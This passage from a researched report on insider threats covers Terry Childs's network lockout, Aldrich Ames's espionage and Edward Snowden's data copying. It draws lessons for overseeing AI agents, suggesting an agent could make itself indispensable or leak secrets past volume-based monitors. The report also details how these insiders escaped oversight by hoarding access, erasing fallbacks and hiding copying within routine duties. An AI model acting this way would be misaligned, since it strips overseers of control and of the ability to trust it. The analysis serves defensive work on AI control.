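By July 2006 Richard Robinson, the chief operating officer of DTIS, had received many complaints about outages, some of which he blamed on unrecorded changes to FiberWAN. A memorandum reminded the engineers to record every change. Childs apparently took it as an attack on his authority, and threatened to go on stress leave if DTIS gave any of the installation work to outsiders. The reminder was also hard to enforce because, according to Datamation's *Rogue Sys Admin Still Haunts San Francisco*, the city kept its change records by hand and relied on whoever made a change to report it.

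### Why his manager waited

In May 2007, Tong learned that Ybanez could not get into the network. A city department was having trouble reaching a state database while Childs was away without his phone or laptop. When Tong told Ybanez to fix it, Ybanez had to explain that he had no access.

In engineering, a single point of failure is a part whose failure stops the whole system. FiberWAN's designers had provided spare routers, but Tong now knew that Childs was a single point of failure. Tong decided not to confront him. Childs was experienced and hard-working but volatile, and Tong feared that he would retaliate by doing less work. Tong was under pressure to finish FiberWAN, which he expected to take another six to nine months, and he hoped to move Childs to another project before Childs's access became a problem. He thought Childs would never damage a network that reflected on his own skill.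 He also believed that, if all else failed, a new administrator could get in using the routers' password recovery feature.

Each month of waiting made Childs harder to replace. The first department had joined FiberWAN in 2006, and by July 2008 more than 65 departments depended on it. DTIS also had few people to spare. Computerworld's *Sorting out the facts in the Terry Childs case* cites sources who said that budget cuts had shrunk the department and that Childs was on call 24 hours a day, all year. An AI developer could come to depend in the same way on an agent whose work nobody else could take over.

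Tong had one chance to test his fallback. When Childs took extended time off, he gave Tong a sealed envelope that he said contained the passwords. Tong did not need them and returned the envelope unopened to prove that he had not used them, so he never found out whether they worked.

In February 2008 the police department's network needed work, and Tong ordered Childs to give Ybanez access. Childs refused, and told Ybanez to call him if the network failed. Tong then demanded the passwords for himself. Childs refused again, saying that nobody else could run FiberWAN and that he had copyrighted the city's configurations. By then the installation was nearly finished and Childs was becoming less predictable, so Tong had more reason to act. At Tong's request, DTIS asked Cisco how to regain access.

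Robinson, who had more power to force the issue, seems to have learned late that only Childs had access. Computerworld reported that this was widely known in DTIS, but the court dates Robinson's discovery to June 2008. Some months earlier, Robinson had learned that Childs had concealed an adult criminal conviction when the city hired him, which was grounds for dismissal.

### Configurations that a power cut would erase

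A router loses its configuration when the power fails if the configuration is stored only in working memory. Experts recommend keeping a copy in permanent memory so that the router can restart by itself. Without that copy, somebody has to load the configuration again, or engineers have to rebuild it if no other copy exists.

Childs kept configurations only in the devices' working memory. The practice came to light in December 2007, after a power cut at the city's Human Services Agency. The agency's device lost its configuration, so the agency could not reconnect to FiberWAN when the power returned. Childs reloaded the configuration. When the agency's information security officer protested, Childs said he wanted to stop anyone with physical access to the device from obtaining the configuration through password recovery.

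Childs offered to disable password recovery instead, and both the security officer and Tong agreed. He then disabled it on the devices at every city department, which also had no backup configurations. He could not disable it on the core routers, so he erased the permanent copies of their configurations. Tong had told him not to rely on working memory and did not know that he was now doing so throughout FiberWAN.

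This removed the fallback Tong had been counting on. Password recovery required a restart, and a restart would now wipe the router, whether a thief or the network's owner did it. DTIS could regain control only if Childs co-operated, if specialists found a way in without a restart, or if it accepted the risk of losing the configurations. Ybanez, who heard about this from Childs, thought it was crazy, because an ordinary power failure could also wipe the routers.

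Childs carried a backup with him on an encrypted disc. After the fire in March 2008, he also installed his own equipment, which let him connect to some routers over a telephone line and restore their configurations, even from home. DTIS had earlier judged such equipment unnecessary and insecure, so it refused to buy any. The connection was useful in an emergency, but it left no record of who had used it.

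In May 2008 DTIS warned its staff of possible layoffs. Childs told a colleague that he wasn't worried, because he had "the keys to the kingdom". He later admitted saying this but called it a joke about his superior skill.

### Twelve days in July 2008

The dispute escalated on 20 June, when the department's new security manager, Jeana Pieralde, arrived unannounced to inventory FiberWAN's devices. Childs ranted at her and photographed her with his phone, and she locked herself in an office. He told Tong, "This means war". Over the next few weeks, Robinson consulted personnel staff, the city attorney's office and the police, and they decided to reassign Childs.

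Childs made FiberWAN harder to enter just before they told him. On 8 July he closed off the last physical way into the five core routers. The next morning he changed the password and set the routers to accept administrator logins from only one computer. He testified that he did this because he would be working at the Hall of Justice that day and wanted access from there.

Robinson met Childs at the Hall of Justice on 9 July. Tong and engineers from DTIS and Cisco listened by speakerphone from the data centre, ready to test any passwords he gave. Childs first claimed he no longer had access, then gave passwords he knew were wrong. He said there were no backup configurations, although the disc that held them was in his backpack. He also told Robinson that management was not qualified to have the passwords. A police inspector joined them after 40 to 60 minutes and warned him that refusing could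 be a crime. Robinson put him on leave, and Childs left with the disc and a city laptop in his backpack.

DTIS staff then searched his locked laboratory and found two padlocked filing cabinets with holes cut in their sides. Cables ran through the holes to working devices that could have let someone outside the building into the network. The staff disconnected the devices and within two days had installed equipment to monitor for intruders. Childs told the police on 10 July that he would not try to enter FiberWAN. He then drove to Nevada with the laptop and the disc, and withdrew almost $10,000 from his bank. Police arrested him when he came home on 12 July.

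The consultants and engineers at first tried only methods that would not interrupt service. By 17 July they had made so little progress that they turned to riskier methods. They also had a deadline, because the data centre's power was due to be shut off on 19 July for building maintenance, and losing power could have erased the configurations. Childs had known the date before his suspension. DTIS postponed the shutdown.

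Childs surrendered the passwords and backups to Mayor Gavin Newsom on 21 July. According to the court, he did so through his attorney, while The Register's *Rogue San Francisco sysadmin coughs up passwords* (2008) describes Newsom visiting him in jail and persuading him. Childs testified that he wanted a handover he could later prove. The first attempt to log in failed, but DTIS regained access after he supplied more information.

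### Childs's defence

Childs argued that he had been protecting the network. He thought management was lax about security, and that Robinson could not be an authorised user because nobody else at DTIS was competent to administer FiberWAN. He also saw the affair as an employment dispute in which the city had ambushed him and then called his refusal a crime.

Some of this had support. Three experts testified that it was unwise to give out an administrator's password over a speakerphone, and a defence expert said that managers do not generally need administrative access. The jurors also struggled with the meaning of "authorised user". One of them, the network engineer Jason Chilton, explained in IT World Canada's *Interview with Terry Childs juror* that the city had no formal policy on who qualified. An e-mail from late June helped persuade them that Robinson did. Childs had created accounts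 for certain routers and switches at his manager's request, and he copied Robinson on the e-mail containing the passwords. This made it hard to see why Robinson had become unfit to receive passwords by 9 July.

The California Court of Appeal answered that Childs knew he was losing the job of network administrator and had arranged the network so that nobody else could do it without his co-operation. It therefore did not matter whether Robinson had the skill to run FiberWAN himself. The court held that no reasonable person in Childs's position would have thought the city permitted him to refuse. It also rejected his claim that the law applied only to outside hackers. California law protects employees for acts reasonably necessary to their work, but it can punish an employee who uses lawful access to shut out other lawful users.

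Childs's security argument explains some of his earlier decisions better than it explains his conduct on 9 July. A careful engineer might refuse to read out a password to a roomful of people, but Childs could have offered to give it to Ybanez privately. Chilton thought Childs could have resolved the matter by creating an account for someone else. Instead, Childs lied about the passwords and the backups. His copyright application also undermines the argument, because it put the previously non-public locations of some devices on file at the Library of Congress, where anyone could inspect them. He testified that he had not known the documents would be open to the public.

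Critics of the conviction still have a reasonable argument. Loyola University Chicago's *Terry Childs*, a set of notes on the affair, warns that a law against denying computer services could catch administrators who make a mistake or insist on better security. The requirement that the denial be deliberate should protect administrators who make honest mistakes, but it gives less protection to those who refuse an unsafe order. The notes are less convincing when they claim that the city went almost two years without the password and nobody seemed to mind. By the court's account, Childs had sole access for about fifteen months, and Tong tried to end it in February 2008.

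Childs's aim remains unclear. The prosecution argued that he wanted to make himself indispensable, and Chilton, one of the jurors, suspected that Childs expected the city to call him back once everyone else had failed. The jury convicted him in April 2010 of one count of disrupting or denying computer services. Some jurors also blamed the city. Chilton told IT World Canada that the dispute would never have gone so far with effective management and policies.

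### The harm done and the harm that became possible

City departments could use FiberWAN without any outage between 9 and 21 July, but DTIS could not diagnose faults, change configurations, appoint a new administrator or remove Childs's access. It had to postpone connecting two more departments. *Disgruntled Employee Holds San Francisco Computer Network Hostage* (Schneier, 2008), a security blog post, first quoted a press report that undoing the damage could cost millions of dollars. Schneier later added that the affair was "not a complete shutdown as much as an admin lock out".

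The city paid outside consultants $646,000 to evaluate FiberWAN and used $220,000 worth of its own staff's time to regain access. *Man Behind S.F. System Lockout Deemed Guilty* (Courthouse News) gives the total as $866,000 and the recovery time as four months. Childs was sentenced to four years in prison, two of them because the loss exceeded $200,000.

In May 2011 the trial court also ordered him to pay $1,485,791 in restitution, a larger sum because it covered more of what the city had spent:

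| When the city spent the money | Amount |
|---|---|
| During the lockout, trying to regain control | $379,861 |
| Afterwards, on security and investigation | $1,105,929 |

About three-quarters of the bill therefore came after DTIS had the passwords. The later spending included a new citywide security system and an investigation into whether Childs could still reach information in the city's databases. Childs objected that nobody had shown he had broken in. The appeal judges replied that the city did not have to wait for a break-in before protecting itself. Because the network had unrecorded connections and hidden equipment, DTIS could not assume that changing the password would keep him out.

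The most serious possible harm was the loss of the configurations. If the power had failed while Childs was refusing to help, the affected routers would have restarted without them. A single failure might have done little, since other routers could take over, but a wider one could have disrupted city services for days. The rebuilding alone would have cost $300,000, by one expert's estimate, which is less than the city actually spent. The city would have had the same problem without any malice if Childs had been in a serious accident during a power cut.

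After the verdict, the prosecutor, Conrad Del Rosario, told ABC7 News that the network "was at risk" once Childs walked away with the passwords, but that he could not say what had been in Childs's mind. The case proves that one administrator can shut an organisation out of its own network for twelve days, but not that Childs would have destroyed the network. He had the means to do so and several days to try before his arrest.

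Within days of regaining access, DTIS made FiberWAN a team project again. By the time of the trial, a new principal engineer shared administrative access with several colleagues, and a backup of the configurations was on a server they could all reach, much as it had been before 2007.

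## Access to secrets: Aldrich Ames at the CIA and Edward Snowden at the NSA

Terry Childs locked San Francisco out of its network, and the city knew the same day. Theft of secrets is harder to notice, because a thief can copy a document and leave the original in place. Aldrich Ames, an officer of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), sold the names of its Soviet sources to the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, and kept his access for almost nine years. At least ten people died after his betrayal. Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, copied a huge archive and gave documents from it to journalists in 2013. The harm he did is still disputed.

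### The job that gave Ames the names

Ames had worked full-time for the CIA for 21 years when he became head of its counterintelligence branch for Soviet operations in September 1983. Counterintelligence means protecting a service against the other side's spies. Ames's branch examined whether the Soviets who secretly gave the CIA information were genuine, and whether the KGB had discovered any of them. He needed the files on these sources to do this, so the post gave him access to every CIA operation worldwide that involved Soviet intelligence officers. The fullest public account of how he used that access is the Senate Intelligence Committee's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (1994), which draws heavily on an inquiry by the CIA Inspector General, the agency's internal watchdog.

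Ames also had permission from his immediate supervisor, the FBI and a CIA field office to meet Soviet officials. From March 1984 he helped the field office look for new sources in the Soviet embassy in Washington. His access to secrets and this permission were each ordinary, but together they gave him secrets to sell and an official reason to meet potential buyers. Senior managers in his division later said they had not known of the meetings and would have stopped them.

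The CIA nearly moved Ames out of his sensitive post in time. He planned to marry Rosario Casas Dupuy, a Colombian, and the agency's counterintelligence staff recommended a less sensitive post for anyone in his position who was marrying a foreigner. The head of the Directorate of Operations, the CIA's clandestine service, accepted the recommendation, but Ames stayed in his post.

### What Ames handed over in 1985

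By early 1985 Ames was getting divorced and had debts that worried him, though he later admitted that it was "not a truly desperate situation". He planned what he called a scam, in which he would sell the KGB the names of two or three Soviets who had offered their services to the CIA, and then stop. The CIA believed that the KGB controlled these volunteers, so the KGB presumably knew their names already. On 16 April he left an envelope at the Soviet embassy containing details of these cases, a page from an internal CIA directory with his own name highlighted, and a request for $50,000. Sergey Chuvakhin, a Soviet diplomat whom Ames was supposed to be assessing as a source, gave him the money on 17 May.

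On 13 June Ames gave Chuvakhin documents that identified more than ten of the best sources the CIA and FBI had. Nobody had asked him for the documents or promised him more money. He had wrapped five to seven pounds of messages in plastic bags and carried them out of headquarters. In the late 1970s the CIA had begun searching people at random as they left, but it soon stopped because staff found the searches inconvenient.

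Ames never fully explained why he went on. He told the committee's chairman that he felt he had crossed a line and could not step back, and that he knew he could now have as much money as he wanted. He also had a practical reason, because some of the people he named worked inside the KGB and could have learned about him and warned the CIA.

The KGB paid Ames $20,000 to $50,000 at most of their later meetings. Late in 1985 it promised him another $2 million, which it would hold for him. By May 1989 he had received more than $1.8 million, and the total may have reached about $2.5 million by his arrest.

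The CIA learned of the first arrests within months. The KGB would normally have left exposed sources alone for a while, because a sudden wave of arrests would alert the other side to a leak. KGB officers told Ames that they regretted putting him in danger but that their political leaders had left them little choice. By the end of 1985, the CIA division that ran Soviet operations knew that something was badly wrong, but investigators were not fairly sure that Ames was the cause until October 1992. Without knowing who was responsible, the CIA could not stop Ames or limit his access.

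### Dead sources and tainted reports

By 1988 the CIA had concluded that it had lost 16 recruited sources in 1985 and 1986. As many as 30 CIA and FBI operations had problems in those years, a figure that includes useful contacts who were not fully recruited. Ames admitted passing on information about more than 100 Soviet and East European cases over his career as a spy. The Senate Intelligence Committee reported that ten agents were executed.

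Like Ames, Edward Lee Howard sold secrets to the KGB in 1985. The CIA had dismissed him in 1983 after a lie-detector test. The CIA was certain that Howard had known about three of the 16 lost sources and thought he might have known about another seven, but he could not have known about the remaining six. Robert Hanssen, an FBI official, also gave the KGB some of the names Ames had given, and the FBI did not catch him until 2001. These overlaps make it hard to say whose information led to each arrest, but Ames admitted betraying virtually every Soviet agent known to him.

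Besides causing deaths, Ames's spying distorted American intelligence on Russia. In 1995 the CIA's director, John Deutch, presented the results of an independent team's 18-month damage assessment (Deutch (1995), *Statement to the Public on the Ames Damage Assessment*). A double agent pretends to work for one service while another controls what he reports. Between 1985 and 1994, tainted reports and Soviet disinformation led the CIA and the Pentagon to overestimate Russian military strength, according to Government Executive's *Rethinking Intelligence* (1996). Some of this material reached presidents.

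This required help from CIA staff. The agency's rules allowed officers to circulate a double agent's report if they clearly warned readers about the source. The Spokesman-Review reported that Deutch's team found 35 reports that had gone to policymakers without a proper warning. According to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA Bureau Seen as Conduit for KGB Information* (1995), the Soviet division was so secretive that it escaped most of the checks other divisions faced, and several of its mid-level officers had passed on reports without revealing that they came from double agents.

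It is less clear how much difference these reports made. Deutch said that their effect on some weapons programmes was negligible and on others measurable, but only at the margin. The Los Angeles Times (1995) reported that he also found "no major instance" in which the Soviets had manoeuvred Western arms negotiators into giving up a military capability. Sceptics argued that a small stream of disinformation could hardly have had much influence on new weapons programmes, which take many years. The deaths of the sources are therefore much firmer evidence of what one insider's access can do than the reports' effect on policy.

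### How Ames kept his access

Ames went on receiving posts with access to secrets, both before and after colleagues began to suspect him:

| Period | Post | What he could see |
|---|---|---|
| 1983–1985 | Head of Soviet counterintelligence branch, headquarters | CIA operations involving Soviet intelligence officers worldwide |
| 1986–1989 | Branch chief, Rome | Agents' true names, plans for meetings and reports |
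| September–December 1989 | Head of Western Europe branch, Soviet division | Nearly all the division's operations in the region |
| 1989–1990 | Head of Czechoslovakia branch, then a promotion panel | Identities and personnel records of all operations officers at one grade |
| 1990–1991 | Analyst, Counterintelligence Center | American double-agent operations |
| September–November 1991 | Head of a KGB working group | The Soviet division's staff and records |
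| 1991–1994 | Counternarcotics Center | Secret messages on a computer network |

His performance did not justify these assignments. One supervisor said Ames was drunk about three times a week in Rome. After an embassy reception in 1987, he passed out in the street and woke up in hospital. He regularly failed to report meetings with Soviet officials. Managers mostly kept such incidents out of his official record, so his next supervisors did not know about them. In 1989 the head of the Soviet division tried to keep him out of the division, but Ames still got a post there, and nobody could later recall how.

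Ames's drinking was a reason to take sensitive work away from him, but it was weak evidence that he was a spy. Several managers told the CIA Inspector General that others in the clandestine service drank more. The Inspector General also pointed out that many people abuse alcohol and few commit espionage, so heavy drinking alone cannot identify a spy.

Ames's spending was a much better clue. He earned less than $70,000 a year, yet in 1989 he paid $540,000 in cash for a house. Between April 1985 and November 1993 he spent at least $1,397,300, more than four times his take-home pay. He said the money came from Rosario's rich family. This was plausible, because in 1988 the CIA had investigated another officer in the same division for living beyond his salary, and his money had come from his spouse's inheritance. But nobody checked Ames's explanation in Colombia until July 1991, when an officer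 sent to Bogotá reported, on very limited information, that the family was well known and financially stable.

Ames passed lie-detector tests in 1986 and 1991. In the 1986 test, he reacted to a question about whether a foreign service had tried to recruit him. He said he was worried that the Soviets might approach him in Rome, and the examiner accepted this explanation. In the 1991 test, he reacted to a question about hidden contacts with foreigners. A different examiner repeated the test four days later and passed him.

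The 1991 examiners did not have the results of a thorough background investigation, which the Office of Security received on the day of the first session. In it, one colleague had said he would not be surprised if Ames turned out to be a spy. Both examiners told the inspector general that the missing information could have significantly changed how they tested him. They also asked only the standard questions about money, because investigators wanted the test to look routine. Passing the test helped Ames because it made the investigators less suspicious.

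Secrecy about the search also helped Ames. Investigators told few people whom they suspected, for fear of alerting a spy, so his supervisors saw no reason to limit his access. In the Counternarcotics Center he received extra computer access, although colleagues had questioned his trustworthiness. He was surprised to find information about double agents there, and passed on a good deal of it. After the FBI took over in 1993, the CIA left his access in place so that he would not realise he was under investigation.

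In January 1986 the CIA's Soviet division sharply reduced the number of people who knew about ongoing operations, and new cases appeared to survive. This is some evidence that tighter limits on access reduced the damage, although Ames had left his counterintelligence post by then. But because the new cases survived, some officers later concluded that whatever had caused the losses was no longer a problem.

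### Narrowing 198 names to one

A small CIA team began looking for the cause of the losses in October 1986. It studied the lost cases without making a formal list of suspects, and spent much of its time on false trails:

- In 1987 a Marine guard said that a colleague, Clayton Lonetree, had let the KGB into the American embassy in Moscow. He took this back, but the team spent months on it.
- In June 1988 the KGB had one of its officers tell the CIA that carelessness had exposed five of the sources. CIA analysts spent the next two years trying to decide whether this was true.
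- In 1991 a CIA officer abroad reported that the KGB had a Soviet-born spy inside the agency. He had probably invented the story to further his career or for money.

The first evidence against Ames came in November 1989, when a colleague who knew him well reported his sudden wealth. The CIA's one investigator for such cases found no record of a mortgage on Ames's house, and the Treasury told him of three large cash transactions. The investigator then went on a two-month training course, and nobody replaced him. When he came back, his superiors sent him abroad to follow other leads. The inspector general concluded that the failure to properly staff the financial inquiry delayed the identification of Ames by at least two years.

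In 1991 the CIA and FBI formed a joint team, which finally listed the employees who had had access to the lost cases. It found 198 and chose 29 for closer attention, partly on instinct. Ames was among the 29, but some team members thought others were more suspicious. He was the only one whose finances the team examined, apparently because only he had shown signs of unexplained wealth.

Bank records separated Ames from the others. In 1992 the investigators found about $1 million in transfers and more than $500,000 in cash deposits that they could not explain by his salary. Many of the dates matched his meetings with Chuvakhin. Ames had stopped reporting these meetings properly in July 1985, but the FBI's Washington office had its own records of them. As with the exchanges that dealt with Leeson and Kerviel, the decisive information came from people whose records the insider could not change.

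The FBI began its own investigation in 1993. In September, agents found a torn note in Ames's rubbish about a secret meeting in Bogotá. They arrested him on 21 February 1994, shortly before he was due to attend a conference in Moscow. He pleaded guilty and received a life sentence.

Ames was careless. He missed meetings with the KGB because he went to the wrong city, and in 1993 he let his boss play games on a laptop that held secret files and a folder named after Ames's KGB contact. The CIA Inspector General wrote that the search took so long "not because he was careful and crafty, but because the Agency effort was inadequate".

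Near the end of Ames's spying, computers had begun to remove a limit on how much he could pass to the KGB. In Rome he could hand over inches of paper at a meeting. After he returned to Washington, he had to leave packages in hiding places, and he complained to the KGB that the packages held too little. The computers at the Counternarcotics Center let him copy messages onto discs, which were far easier to carry, but the FBI arrested him before he could take full advantage of this. Snowden's case shows what could happen when an insider can take much more material.

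### How an administrator could read so much

Snowden moved to Hawaii in March 2012 to work as a systems administrator for Dell, an NSA contractor. His job was to keep computers running for other people. This included moving large numbers of files between servers, but did not require him to study their contents. Most of what is public about his access comes from the House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016), which is hostile to him and heavily redacted.

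The committee found that Snowden began copying documents in bulk on 12 July 2012. He collected material from the NSA's internal network and from the secret web pages of other agencies. He also used his administrator's rights to search colleagues' personal drives and persuaded several colleagues to give him their login details so he could see files closed to him. Snowden has denied stealing passwords or tricking colleagues into helping him.

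Snowden could read more than his job required because the permissions needed to repair a system often also allow reading what is on it. Under the principle of least privilege, each person or program should have only the access its present task needs. A strict version would let an administrator move a colleague's files but open them only when a particular repair required it. The NSA instead relied on administrators not to open the files.

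Snowden's ordinary duties also concealed his copying, much as Leeson's authorised trading concealed his losses. Because Snowden moved large amounts of data for work, the NSA's systems did not flag the extra traffic. Another administrator noticed that his personal drive was unusually full and asked about it. Snowden gave an explanation that fitted his job, and the colleague apparently did not investigate further.

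In March 2013 Snowden became an analyst for another contractor, Booz Allen Hamilton, and gained access to more documents. Two months later he told his supervisor that he needed medical leave, and flew to Hong Kong. Booz Allen reported him to the NSA's security office on 5 June, the day *The Guardian* published the first article based on his documents. Almost eleven months had passed since he began copying documents in bulk. Snowden named himself as the source on 9 June, so the NSA did not need a search like the one for Ames.

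Vetting had also failed to reveal some earlier concerns. Snowden had been a technician at the CIA, where supervisors repeatedly counselled him about his behaviour. The NSA looked him up in a shared security database in 2009, about three weeks before the addition of an entry that later led the CIA to refuse him access. The database did not alert the NSA to the new entry. Two years later, another contractor did a routine background check without speaking to Snowden's CIA supervisors or to any character witnesses beyond the two he had listed, his mother and his girlfriend.

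The committee thought that fairly simple measures would have greatly reduced what Snowden took, or stopped him. One was to require a second person's approval before anybody moved data onto portable storage. This is similar to the segregation of duties in a bank, but applied to copying data. The NSA drew up a list of improvements after his disclosures, but many were unfinished in July 2014 and four were still unfinished in August 2016.

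The Defense Department's inspector general reviewed the NSA's progress that same month. The inspector general found that the NSA had not fully introduced technology to oversee privileged users, effectively reduced the number of those users or of people authorised to transfer data, or consistently secured its server racks. More than three years after Snowden's enormous breach, the agency still had not finished tightening privileged access.

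### Touched, taken and published

The House Intelligence Committee has described the figure of 1.5 million documents inconsistently. Its *Intelligence Committee Approves Snowden Report* (2016), released in September, stated as fact that Snowden had stolen that many. Its *Intel Committee Releases Declassified Snowden Report* (2016), a press release from December, called the figure an estimate. The review itself gives "more than 1.5 million" in one place and "nearly 1.5 million" in another. Its count excludes 374,000 blank documents that Snowden also downloaded.

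The number comes from investigators who reconstructed Snowden's activity afterwards. It is therefore best to keep several quantities apart:

- Touched: Snowden could open or search many files without copying them. The public version of the review gives no total for these.
- Taken: the committee says that Snowden "removed" about 1.5 million documents. This probably means that he copied them out of their proper places on the networks. A footnote distinguishes removing data from the network from later moving it to portable storage, so the public text does not prove that every file left the building.
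- Published: by 19 August 2016, news organisations had published or mentioned less than one-tenth of one per cent of the total, which means fewer than 1,500 documents.

Nobody outside government can say how many documents Snowden gave to journalists, or whether any foreign service obtained the rest. The committee thought even Snowden probably did not know everything in the archive.

The official damage reviews covered different sets of documents. The Defense Department examined all 1.5 million, on the cautious assumption that an adversary might have any of them. The intelligence agencies began with those that had appeared in the media. They grouped separately the documents that Snowden had probably collected along with the published ones, and had no plan to assess the great majority of the documents. Both reviews are useful, but they are not interchangeable, because the first estimated the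 most harm that could follow and the second estimated the harm from what had become public.

### Whether Snowden did harm

In June 2013 federal prosecutors filed a criminal complaint charging Snowden with theft of government property and two counts of communicating secret information without authorisation. He flew on to Moscow that month and Russia gave him asylum, so he has never stood trial and no court has tested the evidence against him. A jury trying him on these charges would not have to decide whether the public gained more from his disclosures than it lost.

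The House committee adopted its review unanimously and concluded that Snowden had done "tremendous damage". It said that most of the documents concerned military, defence and intelligence programmes and had nothing to do with Americans' privacy. It also said that some disclosures had cut off sources of intelligence that had saved American lives, while others had sped up a loss of access already under way. By the committee's account, the government had spent hundreds of millions of dollars repairing the damage and would eventually spend billions.

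The Defense Department's review identified 13 high-risk issues, eight of which concerned military capabilities. The House Intelligence Committee warned that American troops would be in greater danger in a future conflict "if the Russian or Chinese governments have access to this information". The warning was conditional, and the public evidence does not show that either government had the full archive. The committee said that Snowden had been in contact with Russian intelligence since he arrived in Moscow, and quoted a Russian legislator who claimed that Snowden had shared secrets. Snowden says he has not given the full archive to anyone.

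The committee had access to classified briefings that its critics lacked, but it did not interview Snowden or his NSA colleagues, to avoid disturbing a possible prosecution. Instead, it interviewed officials who had read reports of interviews with those colleagues. The passages that might prove particular damage are still classified, so readers cannot check most of the evidence that convinced the committee.

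Barton Gellman, a journalist who received documents from Snowden and reported on them for the *Washington Post*, replied in September 2016 that the committee had basic facts about Snowden wrong. The committee wrote that Snowden never obtained the equivalent of a high-school diploma and left army training with shin splints rather than broken legs. Gellman countered that official records showed Snowden had passed the school-equivalency examination, and that he had suffered stress fractures in both legs. In two footnotes to its review that make its position look less secure, the committee mentioned an associate of Snowden's who claimed to have seen the school records and conceded that untreated shin splints can develop into stress fractures.

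The review has other inconsistencies. Its summary says Snowden "doctored his performance evaluations", but the body describes a change to the font in the CIA's review software. It also says that no colleague recalled him questioning the legality or morality of American intelligence work, although one had heard him say that the government had overreached on surveillance. Such inconsistencies are a reason to be cautious about the committee's account of Snowden's character and motives, and to want independent support for its claims about damage, though they don't show that the archive was harmless.

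Courts and official reviewers provide the best support for Snowden's side. The first document *The Guardian* published was a secret court order requiring the phone company Verizon to give the NSA records of its customers' calls. The records showed who had called whom, when and for how long, but not what people said. The NSA collected them in bulk from several companies, mostly about people nobody suspected of anything.

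In January 2014 a majority of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, concluded that the law did not authorise this programme. The board also found no case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation involving a threat to the United States. A federal appeals court in New York ruled in May 2015 that the programme went beyond what Congress had authorised, and Congress ended the NSA's bulk collection of phone records the following month. In 2020 an appeals court in California also found that the programme was unlawful.

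These findings make it hard to treat every disclosure as damage. Exposing an unlawful programme may deprive an agency of intelligence and still benefit the people whose records the agency collected. But the rulings concerned phone records, and most of the archive was about other things. A defence of the Verizon disclosure does not automatically justify disclosing a document about military capabilities, and harm from that document would not make the phone programme lawful.

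People also disagree about whether Snowden could have raised his concerns without going to the press. The committee found no sign that he had complained about surveillance to an inspector general or to Congress, and argued that the law would have protected him if he had. Snowden claimed he had told more than ten officials about his concerns, and that as a contractor he had no adequate protection from reprisals. The committee conceded that the main whistleblower law for intelligence staff did not explicitly prohibit reprisals, but pointed to a Defense Department regulation that did. It is unclear what a complaint would have achieved, because the secret surveillance court had repeatedly approved the phone programme and Congress's intelligence committees already knew about it.

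Snowden's motives are also hard to establish. He said that his "breaking point" came in March 2013, when the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, testified to Congress. The committee replied that he had started copying documents eight months earlier, two weeks after a manager reprimanded him over an angry e-mail. On that timeline, Clapper's testimony could not have prompted the copying, although it may have influenced the decision to publish. The timeline also does not prove that the reprimand prompted the copying.

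### A few names and a vast archive

Thefts of secrets differ in volume and in sensitivity, meaning how much harm a single item can do in the wrong hands. Snowden took far more than Ames did, if the committee's count is even roughly right. But Ames gave the KGB information it could act on at once. The people in his documents lived within its reach, and one identifying detail could be enough to have someone arrested and shot, even if most of the pages in his plastic bags were worthless.

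Safeguards based on volume therefore protect against only some thefts. An alarm for unusually large transfers might have caught Snowden if his job had not made such transfers normal. It would do little to stop someone who memorises ten names. An AI developer that watches only for large transfers could miss an agent that reveals a single password. Limiting who can see the most sensitive items addresses this danger more directly, and the CIA tried this when it restricted access to its new Soviet cases.

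Stealing a large volume of documents creates a different problem, because the owner may never learn which ones mattered or who has read them. In Snowden's case, the Defense Department had to plan for the possibility that adversaries had all 1.5 million documents, and that planning was expensive whether or not they did. In Ames's case, the CIA could connect specific betrayals with people who disappeared, ten of whom were executed. Officials, journalists and courts are still arguing about how much harm the exposure of Snowden's archive did and whom it served.

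## What set the size of the damage

Kerviel, a junior trader, lost far more money than Leeson, who ran an office. Childs could have cut off a whole city's network, but did little harm that users noticed. The insiders' access explains part of the difference in damage, and what stopped them explains much of the rest.

| | Leeson | Kerviel | Childs | Ames | Snowden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access held | Trading with the bank's money and keeping the records | Trading within a €125 million desk limit | Running the city's network | Files on Soviet sources | Running NSA computers, later analysis |
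| Access gained beyond the job | Cash from London on unchecked requests | Entering "provisions" meant for assistants | Sole hold on passwords and backups | Extra computer access in his last post | Colleagues' drives and, by the House committee's account, their logins |
| Outside party needed | Exchanges | Exchanges and brokers | None | KGB | Journalists |
| Time to detection | About two and a half years | About two and a half years | Sole access: a month or two; lockout: same day | Almost nine years | Almost eleven months |
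| Who noticed | Barings staff, after he fled | Accounts department | His manager | CIA and FBI investigators | His employer and the press |
| What ended it | His flight and the bank's ruin | The bank sold his position | He gave up the passwords | Arrest | His own departure |
| Measured harm | £927 million and the bank | €4.9 billion | $1.5 million in restitution, no outage | At least ten deaths | Disputed |

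### Rate, time and reach

A simple account fits most of these cases. Harm builds up at some rate until somebody stops the insider, or until the insider has done everything the access allows:

harm = rate × time, up to a cap set by reach.

The rate is the average harm per day. The time runs from the first harmful act until the harm stops, so it is usually a little longer than the time to detection. For example, Barings lost another £100 million closing Leeson's positions after he fled, and San Francisco paid about three-quarters of its bill after Childs gave up the passwords.

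Early on, Ames came close to doing all the harm his access allowed. On one day in June 1985 he handed over most of the CIA's and FBI's best sources. If the CIA had caught him that week, it might have got some of them out of the Soviet Union. Catching him in 1988 instead of 1994 would have been too late for most of them, though it would have protected the operations he betrayed later. Childs fell much further short of the harm he could have done. His access extended to more than 65 city departments, but the network kept running throughout the lockout, so its users suffered almost no daily harm.

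Explaining the damage by rate and time works least well for Snowden. Rate and time determine how many documents he could copy, but the harm depends on what they contained and who read them. The harm the two traders did was measured in money, so its rate can be calculated.

### Barings' losses per day

Leeson lost about £200 million in roughly thirty months, up to the end of 1994, and another £627 million in the 58 days to 27 February 1995:

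£200 million ÷ 913 days ≈ £0.2 million a day

£627 million ÷ 58 days ≈ £11 million a day

The rate therefore rose about fiftyfold, and even the second figure understates how suddenly the losses came. At the end of January, losses were only a quarter of the eventual total, according to the Singapore inspectors' findings reported in The Independent's *Cover-up sealed the fate of Barings*. Most of the rest came in the last two weeks of February. Barings suffered a quarter of its gross losses on the worst day alone. That must have been at least £200 million, as much as it lost in the first thirty months.

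The rate of loss rose because Leeson's positions grew. When the Nikkei fell by 1,000 points on 23 January, he bought heavily, and his total exposure reached $27 billion, according to The Independent. A 1 per cent move against those positions would have cost $270 million.

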